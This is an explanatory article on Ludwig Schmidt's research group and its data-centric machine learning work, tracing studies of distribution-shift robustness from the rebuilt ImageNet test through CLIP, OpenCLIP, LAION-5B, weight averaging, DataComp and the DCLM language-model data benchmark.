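# Ludwig Schmidt's research group and its influence on data-centric machine learning

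## The group, its members and the question it began with

Ludwig Schmidt is a computer scientist at Stanford University and a member of technical staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He and his students study how training data affects what a machine learning model can do, especially how well it performs on inputs unlike those it was trained on. They are known mostly for work they have released for free, including OpenCLIP, an open version of a model that links images and text, and DataComp and DCLM, two benchmarks in which competitors change the training data but keep the model and training method fixed. Researchers call this kind of work data-centric. Machine learning benchmarks had usually kept the dataset fixed and compared new algorithms.

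The group's interest in data grew out of an older puzzle about why image classifiers that did well on a standard test did noticeably worse on new photographs gathered in almost the same way. Most methods for making classifiers more robust did not help.

### Career and supervision

Schmidt earned his first degree at Cambridge in 2011 and his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and visited the robotics team at Toyota Research, according to the University of Washington's page *Ludwig Schmidt*. Washington hired him as an assistant professor in 2021. By the time he gave the 2024 workshop talk *A data-centric view on reliable generalization*, he was working at Anthropic, on leave from Washington and about to join Stanford.

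Stanford Data Science noted Schmidt's move to Stanford in a May 2025 welcome notice, *Meet New SDS Faculty Ludwig Schmidt at the Causal Science Center Conference*, which describes his work at Anthropic in the past tense. A year later, however, the biography for a talk by Schmidt (2026), *Data for training and evaluating agents*, lists his Stanford and Anthropic posts as current.

"Schmidt's group" is a loose term, because his formal tie to its best-known members varies. Of the doctorates that matter most here, he was the sole supervisor only of Gardner (2024), *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data*, on models for spreadsheet-like tables. He shared the others with Washington colleagues. Ali Farhadi co-chaired Wortsman (2023), *Robust and reliable large-scale transfer learning*, Sewoong Oh co-chaired Nguyen (2026), *Data as Foundation*, and Alexander Ratner was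 the second adviser of Li (2026), *Systematic Explorations for Data-Efficient LLM Training*. Like Schmidt, two of these former students went into industry. Mitchell Wortsman writes on his page, *Mitchell Wortsman*, that he works on the pretraining team at Anthropic, and Oh lists Thao Nguyen at Anthropic on his page, *Sewoong Oh*.

Other central figures were not Schmidt's doctoral students. Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Farhadi supervised Gabriel Ilharco, who wrote *Building the Next Generation of Multimodal Models* (2024) at Washington. Samir Gadre was Shuran Song's student at Columbia University, where he wrote *Large-scale model training* (2025). Alex Fang's degree and supervisor are unconfirmed. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) lists him at both Apple and Stanford. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and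 colleagues, 2025), from later that year, lists him at Stanford, with the work done while he was at Apple. Schmidt co-authored both papers. Gadre, Ilharco and Fang share first authorship of DataComp, the group's most visible project, and Schmidt is not known to have supervised any of them.

Ilharco's acknowledgements give the clearest evidence of how Schmidt helped people he did not formally supervise. Ilharco names Schmidt first among his mentors and credits him with encouraging him to take on hard problems, think long-term and enjoy working in large teams. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but the remark about large teams is consistent with the DCLM paper, which Li's own page, *Jeffrey W. Li*, lists with 59 authors. Nguyen writes that her supervisors, Schmidt and Oh, encouraged her to take up data curation when she started her doctorate, and that she met many of her co-authors through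 Schmidt.

At Stanford, Schmidt now co-advises two doctoral students, Etash Guha and John Yang (Stanford University, *Ludwig Schmidt*), and teaches a seminar on training data.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

The line of work began before the group existed, at Berkeley, where Schmidt and three colleagues, including Recht and Roelofs, wrote *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its standard version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. For most of a decade, researchers had ranked their classifiers by accuracy on the same 50,000 held-out images. This was risky because if thousands of people keep whatever scores best on one test, the winning classifiers may be fitted to its quirks.

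Recht and colleagues checked by recreating the test set. They returned to Flickr, a source of the original pictures, and collected candidates from a similar period. They paid crowd workers to pick out the images that showed the named object. The share of workers who picked an image, its "selection frequency", measured how clearly the image fitted its label. They then chose ten images for each category, 10,000 in all, so that the selection frequencies resembled those of the old test set. They did something similar for CIFAR-10, a much smaller benchmark of tiny images in ten categories.

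Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test. The authors estimated that the ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress in the field.

The results are evidence against the obvious explanation, overfitting to the old test. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, gains on the old test should have shrunk on the new one, and the newest and best models should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models were failing on slightly harder images.

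The difficulty of the new test set depended on small choices in how the team selected images. When the team required a higher selection frequency, meaning that a larger share of workers had picked each image, the average ImageNet drop shrank from about 12 points to about 3. With only the images that workers picked most often, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test set. Two procedures that both look like faithful copies of the original can therefore give average scores about 14 points apart.

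*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) challenged this matching step. A selection frequency based on a handful of workers is a noisy estimate. If the new pool of candidates is worse on average than the old one, some images that appear to match the originals are really less clear and were selected more often by chance. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. The correction makes the headline drop much less striking, but it does less to weaken the finding that later work built on, that old and new accuracy rise together along a line.

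### Effective robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tuned on and the data it is used on. Ilharco separates two kinds. In a synthetic shift, someone alters existing images, for instance by adding noise, changing the contrast or making tiny adversarial edits designed to fool the model. Natural shifts arise in the data itself, from differences in lighting, country, picture style or how the people who label were recruited. He says there is reason to expect better of the models because humans often do about equally well on both sides of such shifts.

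By 2020 there were many methods for making classifiers robust, and researchers had tested most of them on synthetic shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020), which Schmidt also co-authored, tested whether the benefits carried over to natural shifts. It evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some were standard models, some used a robustness method, and others were trained on more data than the standard ImageNet training set.

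Raw accuracy cannot settle the question, since a better model tends to do better everywhere. So the authors fitted a line to the ordinary models, with accuracy on the reference test along one axis and accuracy on the shifted test along the other. Effective robustness is what a model achieves beyond that line:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the line predicts from the reference test

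Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the line for ordinary models is: predicted shifted accuracy = 1.1 × reference accuracy − 20.

| Invented model | Reference accuracy | Line predicts | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 70% | 57% | 57% | 0 points |
| B, ordinary but stronger | 80% | 68% | 68% | 0 points |
| C | 70% | 57% | 65% | +8 points |
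| D | 60% | 46% | 57% | +11 points |

Model B beats C on the shifted data but has no effective robustness, because its score there is what its reference accuracy predicts. C scores higher than its reference accuracy predicts. Model D has the highest effective robustness in the table, which shows a weakness in the measure. If D is model A after a "robustness" treatment, the treatment has gained nothing on shifted data and lost ten points on the reference test. Taori and colleagues therefore also reported relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy from the untreated model. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

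(The real line is not quite so simple. The authors fitted it after converting accuracies to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%.)

Most of the robustness methods fell on or near the line for natural shifts. Robustness to synthetic corruption was a poor predictor of robustness to real variation. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which lifted models above the line in several cases, though not all, and left most of the gap in place. This suggested that data mattered, but did not establish it, since the models with more data also differed from the rest in other ways. Gardner later found a similar pattern in tabular data, where simple standard models with low error on familiar data were also among the most robust under shift.

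In Schmidt's 2024 talk at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), "reliable generalization" most likely means keeping accuracy high and steady when the data changes. The organisers published no abstract, so this reading is based on his students' theses and the talk's full title, which mentions ImageNet, LAION-5B (a public set of captioned web images) and DataComp. Ilharco describes the goal in nearly the same terms. Wortsman, however, uses "reliable" pretraining to mean training runs that do not suddenly become unstable.

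### CLIP and a result nobody could take apart

In 2021 Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model that sat far above the line, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Its pretraining, the first large run on broad data, used 400 million captioned images from the web, roughly 300 times the number of images in ImageNet. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the networks on batches of image-caption pairs so that each image's numbers move closer to those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

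A model built like this can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples of the task, which is known as zero-shot use. To check whether a photograph shows a lemon, a user writes a short caption for each candidate category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the caption whose numbers are closest to the image's.

Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet test. On the rebuilt test set from 2019, ResNet-101 fell to 64.3% and CLIP to 70.1%. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, ResNet-101 scored 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%. This was a far larger gain than most methods had achieved in the 2020 study, where accuracy on other test sets had stayed close to what accuracy on the original test predicted.

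CLIP's effective robustness was also easy to lose. Fine-tuning means further training all of a pretrained model, or only its final layer, on data for one task. When Wortsman and his collaborators fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, its accuracy there rose but its effective robustness fell. Users seemed to have to choose between better accuracy on the data they had and robustness on data they had not seen.

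ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet and CLIP on other data, so a trend line fitted to ImageNet models may be the wrong baseline for CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), including Schmidt, examined this problem in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. When they controlled for accuracy on several reference tests, one for each kind of training data, CLIP's apparent advantage shrank. CLIP still scores higher on the shifted tests, but it is less certain how far those scores exceed what its training data would lead one to expect.

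In 2021 the more pressing difficulty was that CLIP differed from the ImageNet models in several ways at once, any of which might have explained the result. It was trained on more images, from different sources, and learned from captions instead of category labels. It also had a different training objective, and in zero-shot use nobody had tuned it to ImageNet. OpenAI kept the 400 million image-caption pairs private, so outsiders who wanted to vary one factor at a time had to train their own models.

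## Tracing robustness to training data, 2021 to 2022

OpenAI kept CLIP's data private, so researchers who wanted to trace the source of its robustness first needed their own training code and a very large set of captioned images.

### Rebuilding CLIP in the open

In July 2021 Ilharco, Wortsman and eleven co-authors, including Schmidt, released OpenCLIP, free software for training models by CLIP's method. It was useful even to people who could not afford to train a full-size model, because effective robustness depends on which trend line a model sits on, and small models are enough to reveal the line. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenCLIP models trained on 15 million image-text pairs or fewer follow the same trend as OpenAI's models, which were trained on 400 million.

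The data came from LAION, an open research community organised partly on Discord. *LAION-5B* (2022), by Christoph Schuhmann and a team that included Wortsman and Schmidt, introduced a public set of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. The team started with about 50 billion images and their accompanying text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each image matched its text, then dropped the poor matches. The cut-off for LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller set, was a similarity of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because OpenAI's model did the scoring, the open dataset still depended partly on the undisclosed data used to train that model.

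Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) combined the code and data in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, training on up to 1,520 graphics processors at a time. Schmidt shared senior authorship with Jenia Jitsev of the Jülich Supercomputing Center, where much of the training ran. The paper's version of OpenAI's L/14 model scored 75.2% on ImageNet without being trained on it, compared with 75.5% for the original, and a larger model reached 78.0%.

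The replication worked, but the open models improved with scale at different rates from OpenAI's. Cherti and colleagues fitted a power law, E = βC^α, where E is the error and C is the compute used in training. A more negative α means that error falls faster. On ImageNet, α was −0.11 for OpenCLIP and −0.16 for OpenAI's models, so ten times the compute would cut the error by about 22% and 31% respectively. The gap was wider on shifted versions of ImageNet, where α was −0.13 for OpenCLIP and −0.24 for OpenAI's models. However, OpenCLIP improved faster on retrieval, which means finding the image that fits a caption or the caption that fits an image.

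Because the architectures were identical and the training recipes nearly so, Cherti and colleagues suspected the data. OpenAI's way of collecting images may have favoured ones like ImageNet's, while LAION's filter kept pairs whose image and text matched closely, and retrieval depends on such matches. This remained a hypothesis because OpenAI's data was still private and its trend was based on only three released models.

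### Ruling out the other causes

Seven months before the scaling study, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) directly investigated the source of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. OpenAI had already found that model architecture and size made no difference to CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues listed five remaining differences between CLIP and ordinary ImageNet classifiers and tried to rule out all but one as the explanation.

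| Possible cause | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Earlier studies that trained on random subsets of a dataset | Accuracy changed, effective robustness did not |
| Captions during training | Captions against category labels on the same images | Roughly the same trend line |
| Captions at test time | Over 100 runs with different wordings, some with random words added | No real gain |
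| Contrastive objective (pulling matching pairs together, pushing others apart) | Image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or no effective robustness |
| Distribution of the training images | Training on Flickr photographs with almost no use of language | Effective robustness close to CLIP's |

Some of the wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. A classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under a distribution shift because it does equally badly on every test set. Mixing random guesses into CLIP's answers produced the same apparent gain.

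Testing the effect of captions required a new dataset, because nobody had a large set of images with both category labels and natural text. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, and an old ImageNet release listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used the addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images, and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text contained the category name in 94% of cases. The researchers trained one model on the captions and others on the labels.

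The caption model reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, while a label model trained on all the same images reached 48.7%. Comparing those two would mix up accuracy and robustness. The closest matches are label models that trained on a fraction of the images (all figures are percentages):

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 (rebuilt test) | ImageNet-R (renditions) | Sketches | ObjectNet (odd angles and settings) |
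|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

Training on captions gave somewhat better results on ObjectNet and somewhat worse results on sketches, but no gain comparable to CLIP's on any test set. Fang and colleagues then initialized the caption model with OpenAI's text network, which had been trained on all 400 million of CLIP's captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

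The last experiment instead kept a dataset known to produce robust models and removed most of the language. The dataset, YFCC-15M, contains nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories to label about 11% of the images, and trained an ordinary classifier on those. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. CLIP trained on the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

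Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. In their account, captions matter indirectly, because they make it possible to train on a far more varied set of images. Radford and colleagues had made a related argument when they introduced CLIP, which was that text from the web is much easier to collect at scale than category labels.

The evidence against captions as the main cause is strong, because that comparison held the images fixed. The evidence for the data distribution is weaker, because it rests on eliminating the other candidates and does not identify which property of the images matters. The experiments also removed one factor at a time from fairly small models, so they cannot exclude a combination of causes, or an effect of captions that appears only with hundreds of millions of pairs. Fang and colleagues also left open why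 masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture, had more effective robustness than the contrastive image-only methods despite training on ImageNet, though they were still far less robust than CLIP.

### Mixing data sources

To compare training distributions, Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on image-text pairs from six sources: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two sets of captioned web images, LAION and Conceptual Captions. Each source supplied between 5 and 15 million pairs.

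No training source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did best on renditions. On ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test from 2019, all six sources fell on the same line. Wikipedia, though carefully curated, did not reliably beat sources with minimal filtering.

When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million Flickr pairs combined with 7.5 million from LAION, the trend line fell between the lines for the separate sources rather than combining the strengths of both. Changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. It stayed in the middle when they used all 30 million pairs, so the cause was not a shortage of data from the better source.

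They explained this with a simplified problem that has two categories. In it, the training data and the two test sets each have a direction, θ for training and θ₁ and θ₂ for the tests. After a transformation that stretches accuracies near 0 and 100%, the accuracies of a trained model are approximately:

first test = K × ρ₁ × cos(θ₁, θ)

second test = K × ρ₂ × cos(θ₂, θ)

ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clear the signal is in each test set, and the cosine measures how well the training data line up with that signal. K covers the amount of training data, its noise and the training method. Dividing the second line by the first cancels K, so the slope of the trend line depends on the kind of training data, not the amount. Pooling two sources averages their directions, which puts the combined slope between the slopes of the separate sources.

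The same mathematics suggests why LAION's filter might work. If an existing model is more robust than one trained on the raw data, keeping only the examples that agree with the existing model improves the slope. Nguyen and colleagues presented this as a possible explanation because they had not shown that OpenAI's CLIP met the condition for Common Crawl.

The dilution result applies only to robustness at a given level of ordinary accuracy. A larger mixed dataset may still produce a more accurate model. The best source also changed from test to test, so a mixture may be a sensible compromise for someone who does not know which shift to expect, even if it gives less robustness than the best source on each test. The experiments do undermine the idea that adding varied sources improves robustness by itself.

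### Averaging weights

Fine-tuning makes CLIP less robust. Schmidt's students and their collaborators developed two remedies, both of which average the weights, or numerical parameters, of several models. Neither remedy changes the training data or shows where CLIP's robustness came from.

The earlier one, WiSE-FT, is the subject of Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. It has two steps. First, fine-tune the pretrained model in the usual way and keep a copy of the original. Then average each weight with its counterpart in the original:

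θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, and α for a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the result is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. If a particular weight is 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, α = 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is a single model, so it costs no more to run than either parent.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted tests |
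|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

It is surprising that this works, because averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a model no better than chance. Here the two models share a starting point, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. The two models also make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted data and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the combined prediction tended to follow whichever model was more accurate on that data.

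The averaging in WiSE-FT also made robustness much less sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning settings. Without it, two runs that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet could differ by as much as 8 points under distribution shift, and this gap could not be predicted from their ImageNet scores.

Weight averaging mainly preserves robustness acquired in pretraining while keeping the accuracy gained in fine-tuning. It also helped on satellite and wildlife-camera images, where the zero-shot CLIP model scored below 30%, adding 3.5 and 6.2 points respectively under shift compared with fine-tuning alone. Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification and left open how to choose the best averaging coefficient, α, for a particular shift, though 0.5 was usually close. Other researchers later applied the method to language models in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025).

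*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to many fine-tuned models. Practitioners normally fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version that scores best on held-out data, and discard the rest. A model soup uses the other versions too, provided they all start from the same pretrained model.

A uniform soup averages every version. This can go wrong, because one bad version spoils the average. A greedy soup ranks the versions by held-out accuracy, starts with the best, and tries adding each of the others in turn. It keeps an addition only if the held-out accuracy of the average does not fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four versions A, B, C and D score 80.0%, 79.5%, 79.0% and 71.0%:

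| Versions in the trial average | Held-out accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | Keep A |
| A and B | 80.6% | Keep B |
| A, B and C | 80.4% | Reject C |
| A, B and D | 76.0% | Reject D |

If a weight is 0.2 in A, 0.4 in B, 0.6 in C and 2.0 in D, it is 0.3 in the greedy soup and 0.8 in the uniform soup.

In a test with 72 fine-tuned versions of a small CLIP model, the best single version scored 80.4% on ImageNet and 47.8% under distribution shift. The greedy soup, made from five of the versions, scored 81.0% and 50.8%. The uniform soup scored 80.0% on ImageNet, slightly below the best single version, but had the highest score of the three under shift, at 51.5%. This makes sense because the greedy procedure selects versions by their accuracy on ImageNet data.

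The headline result came from a much larger model than CLIP, trained on JFT-3B, a private Google dataset. A greedy soup of 14 out of 58 fine-tuned versions reached 90.94% on ImageNet, narrowly beating the previous record of 90.88%. Under distribution shift, the soup scored 85.0%, against 84.4% for the version that scored best on held-out data. Wortsman and colleagues also found smaller gains for a model pretrained on a narrower dataset.

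### Training images that resemble the test

One objection to the data explanation is that CLIP may have done well on the sketch and cartoon tests because it had already seen similar pictures. Sketches and cartoons are common on the web, but unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet photographs.

A Tübingen-based team that included no one from Schmidt's group tested this twice. In the first study, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues added ImageNet's training images to a deduplicated LAION set of about 200 million images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining training set was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was.

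For the sketch test this meant deleting 8.3 million images, which lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy would score only about 14%, so close matches accounted for a small part of CLIP's advantage. However, the procedure removed a sketch of a dog only if it closely resembled one in the test, and millions of other sketches stayed in the training data.

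The second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed the whole category of renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Annotators labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, renditions or ambiguous. The team trained classifiers on most of these labels and used them to extract 57 million images that were almost certainly natural. A CLIP model trained on these images averaged 22.0% on seven rendition tests, compared with 40.7% for one trained on 57 million random LAION images. On natural images the two models were almost equal, at 36.9% and 37.6%.

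When the team replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, accuracy on the rendition tests returned to 40.5%, with no loss on the natural ones. This suggests that the drop came from the lack of renditions, not from the loss of ambiguous images that the strict selection had also discarded. It also qualifies the dilution result, since adding the kind of image used in a test can greatly improve accuracy on that test with almost no loss elsewhere.

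Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe their finding as a refinement of Fang's conclusion. It supports the claim that data determines robustness, but it also shows that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles, such as sketches and paintings, came from training on images in those styles. The model trained only on natural images was still as robust as full CLIP to natural shifts, including new photographs, odd viewpoints and pictures chosen to fool older classifiers. The web may also supply many odd viewpoints, and the study did not remove those from the training data.

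### Captions or images alone

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) returned to the role of captions with a more controlled comparison in *Data or Language Supervision*, which Schmidt co-advised. They compared CLIP with DINO, a method that learns from images without any text. DINO usually makes a weaker visual component for models that answer questions about pictures, but CLIP has usually been trained on far more data. Liu and colleagues trained both on the same 10 million images from DataComp, the group's later data benchmark, with the same architecture and number of passes over the data.

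With a simple classifier on top, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and DINO scored 66.4%. They scored 53.0% and 53.5% on ImageNet-V2, and 82.8% and 86.0% on a rebuilt version of CIFAR-10. Captions gave no advantage in robustness, as Fang and colleagues had found, but they did help with other tasks. CLIP was far better than DINO at distinguishing car models (74.7% against 54.1%), and question-answering models built on CLIP were better at reading text in images than those built on DINO (47.5% against 40.0%).

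This is a fairly undemanding test of the data explanation, though. Both robustness tests closely reproduce older ones, and Nguyen's six sources had all produced similar results on one of them, ImageNet-V2. Liu and colleagues did not report results on sketches, renditions or ObjectNet, where training data had made the most difference. They attribute general accuracy and robustness to the scale of the data, but their controlled runs held scale fixed. The official DINO model scored 76.1% on ImageNet after more passes over only 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, well above the version trained on 10 million web images.

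## Making the dataset the object of competition, from 2023

By the end of 2022, Schmidt's students and their collaborators had good evidence that training data shaped robustness, but no systematic way to build better datasets. Most researchers treated a dataset as fixed once it was released. Models trained on a new dataset often also differed from earlier models in size, settings or training time, so it was hard to tell what the data had contributed.

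### DataComp

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) reversed the usual benchmark by fixing the model, training code and compute and having entrants compete on the training set. Each entrant assembles a set of image-text pairs, trains a CLIP model on it from scratch, and evaluates the model on 38 tests without further training. The tests include ImageNet, six distribution shifts, satellite photographs, tissue scans and image retrieval.

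The rules fix the amount of training but let entrants choose the size of the dataset. At the largest scale, every model is trained on 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats, so a set of 6.4 billion pairs is used twice and a set of 3.2 billion four times. Entrants can therefore test whether discarding data improves the model.

DataComp has two tracks. In one, entrants filter a shared pool of candidate data called CommonPool. In the other, they may bring data from anywhere, provided it does not overlap with the tests. The team built CommonPool from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, which held about 88 billion distinct pairs of image addresses and captions. They tried to download about 40 billion of these and obtained 16.8 billion. They removed unsafe text and explicit images, then near-copies of test images, and drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the rest. They also blurred faces.

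Few universities could afford to train on that pool, so the benchmark has four scales, from 12.8 million pairs to 12.8 billion, each ten times the size of the one before. A training run took 4 hours on one graphics processor at the smallest scale and 81 hours on 512 of them at the largest.

The team's own best filter keeps only the pairs that pass two tests:

1. OpenAI's CLIP model scores how well each image matches its caption, and the pair must be in the top 30%.
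2. The image must resemble something in ImageNet. The team sorted the images with usable English captions into 100,000 clusters, found the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training image, and kept everything in those clusters.

At the largest scale the results were as follows (scores out of 100):

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Shifted tests | Retrieval | Average of all 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
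| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 61.2 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION's method | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 63.7 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Caption match only | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 65.5 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Caption match and ImageNet resemblance | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 67.9 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

OpenAI's CLIP model, with the same architecture and compute, scored 75.5% on ImageNet, 3.7 points below the winner. The unfiltered data does not explain the gain. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's filter to CommonPool at the second-largest scale, the resulting model scored 55.3% on ImageNet, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of LAION's own data.

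The ImageNet figure overstates the winning filter's general benefit, though, because the filter selects for resemblance to ImageNet. Adding this test to the caption match raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points but the overall average by only 1.3. Both tests also rely on OpenAI's CLIP, so the dataset shares LAION's indirect dependence on private data. Compared with no filtering, accuracy rose by 6.9 points on ImageNet and 6.7 on the shifted tests, but these gains don't show that the better data increased effective robustness.

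In the open track, adding four outside datasets to caption-filtered data from the pool raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points at the second-largest scale, so mixing sources can improve accuracy even if it dilutes robustness.

### Data filtering networks

*Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Madappally Jose and colleagues, 2023) found that a better CLIP model does not necessarily choose better training data, so models cannot be improved simply by having each one select data for the next. The researchers used a range of CLIP models to filter the same DataComp pool, then trained a new model on each filtered dataset. A filter's ImageNet accuracy did not predict the accuracy of the model trained on its selection. One filter with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's models worked as well as they did.

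A filter's performance depended on how clean its own training data was. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million well-matched pairs from Conceptual 12M, a set of captioned web images, and replaced a growing share with raw web data. The resulting models' ImageNet accuracy fell gradually as that share grew, but even a small share of raw data made filtering with them only slightly better than not filtering. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a plausible reason is that training on badly matched pairs teaches a model to accept the pairs a filter should reject.

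To build their best filter, they started from OpenAI's weights and trained a small CLIP model on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and two captioning datasets, and used weight averaging to limit overfitting. Keeping the top 15% of CommonPool gave a dataset of about 2 billion pairs. A model trained on this dataset, the same size as DataComp's winner, reached 81.4% on ImageNet. The average over the 38 tests rose much less, from 66.3 to 66.9. In a smaller trial, fine-tuning the filter also helped more on ImageNet, adding 5.4 points there and 1.0 on average.

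The right amount of filtering also depends on the training budget. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed that the best data quickly loses value when it is repeated in training, so a longer run may need a looser filter. DataComp largely hides this problem because its pool grows with the compute, so its winning filter leads to about nine passes over the data it keeps at every scale.

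### DCLM

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built the equivalent benchmark for language models, *DataComp-LM* (DCLM). The pool contains 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion web documents, all the text in Common Crawl from before 2023. The five scales range from a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion. Entrants either filter the pool or mix in other sources, and 53 tests measure the resulting model's performance.

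Many of those tests are multiple-choice, and small models often do little better than guessing. The main score, called CORE, averages 22 of the steadier tests after adjusting for this:

adjusted score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) ÷ (1 − accuracy from guessing)

A model that gets 40% on a test with four options therefore scores 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 20%.

Li and colleagues then used the benchmark to build a dataset of their own, comparing alternatives at each step.

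A web page is mostly code, menus and links, so its text has to be extracted. Many earlier datasets used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. Extracting the text afresh with the program resiliparse raised the CORE score from 20.7 to 24.1. Another program, trafilatura, did about as well but was eight times slower.

The team discarded spam and similar pages using the rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset. They removed duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of what a program has already seen. A more common method gave nearly the same accuracy but was harder to run on very large collections.

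**Choosing good documents.** This step made the largest difference. The team trained a simple classifier, fastText, which looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words, on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages. The other half were examples of what to look for, and the choice of these examples mattered a great deal (models with 7 billion parameters, keeping the top 10% of documents):

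| Examples of good text | CORE |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers (OpenHermes 2.5) and popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, roughly as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

The classifier beat more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether each document was useful. Human judgements of quality also poorly predicted which documents improved a model. Adding Wikipedia, books and other sources thought to be better to the filtered data lowered CORE by 1.2 points, although the same additions helped three weaker web datasets.

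The result was DCLM-Baseline, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 2.6 trillion tokens scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. In 2024 that was the best result for a model of its size with public training data, 6.6 points above the previous leader, MAP-Neo. The score was close to that of Llama 3 8B (66.2%), which Meta had trained with 6.6 times the compute, but well below that of Qwen-2 (71.9%).

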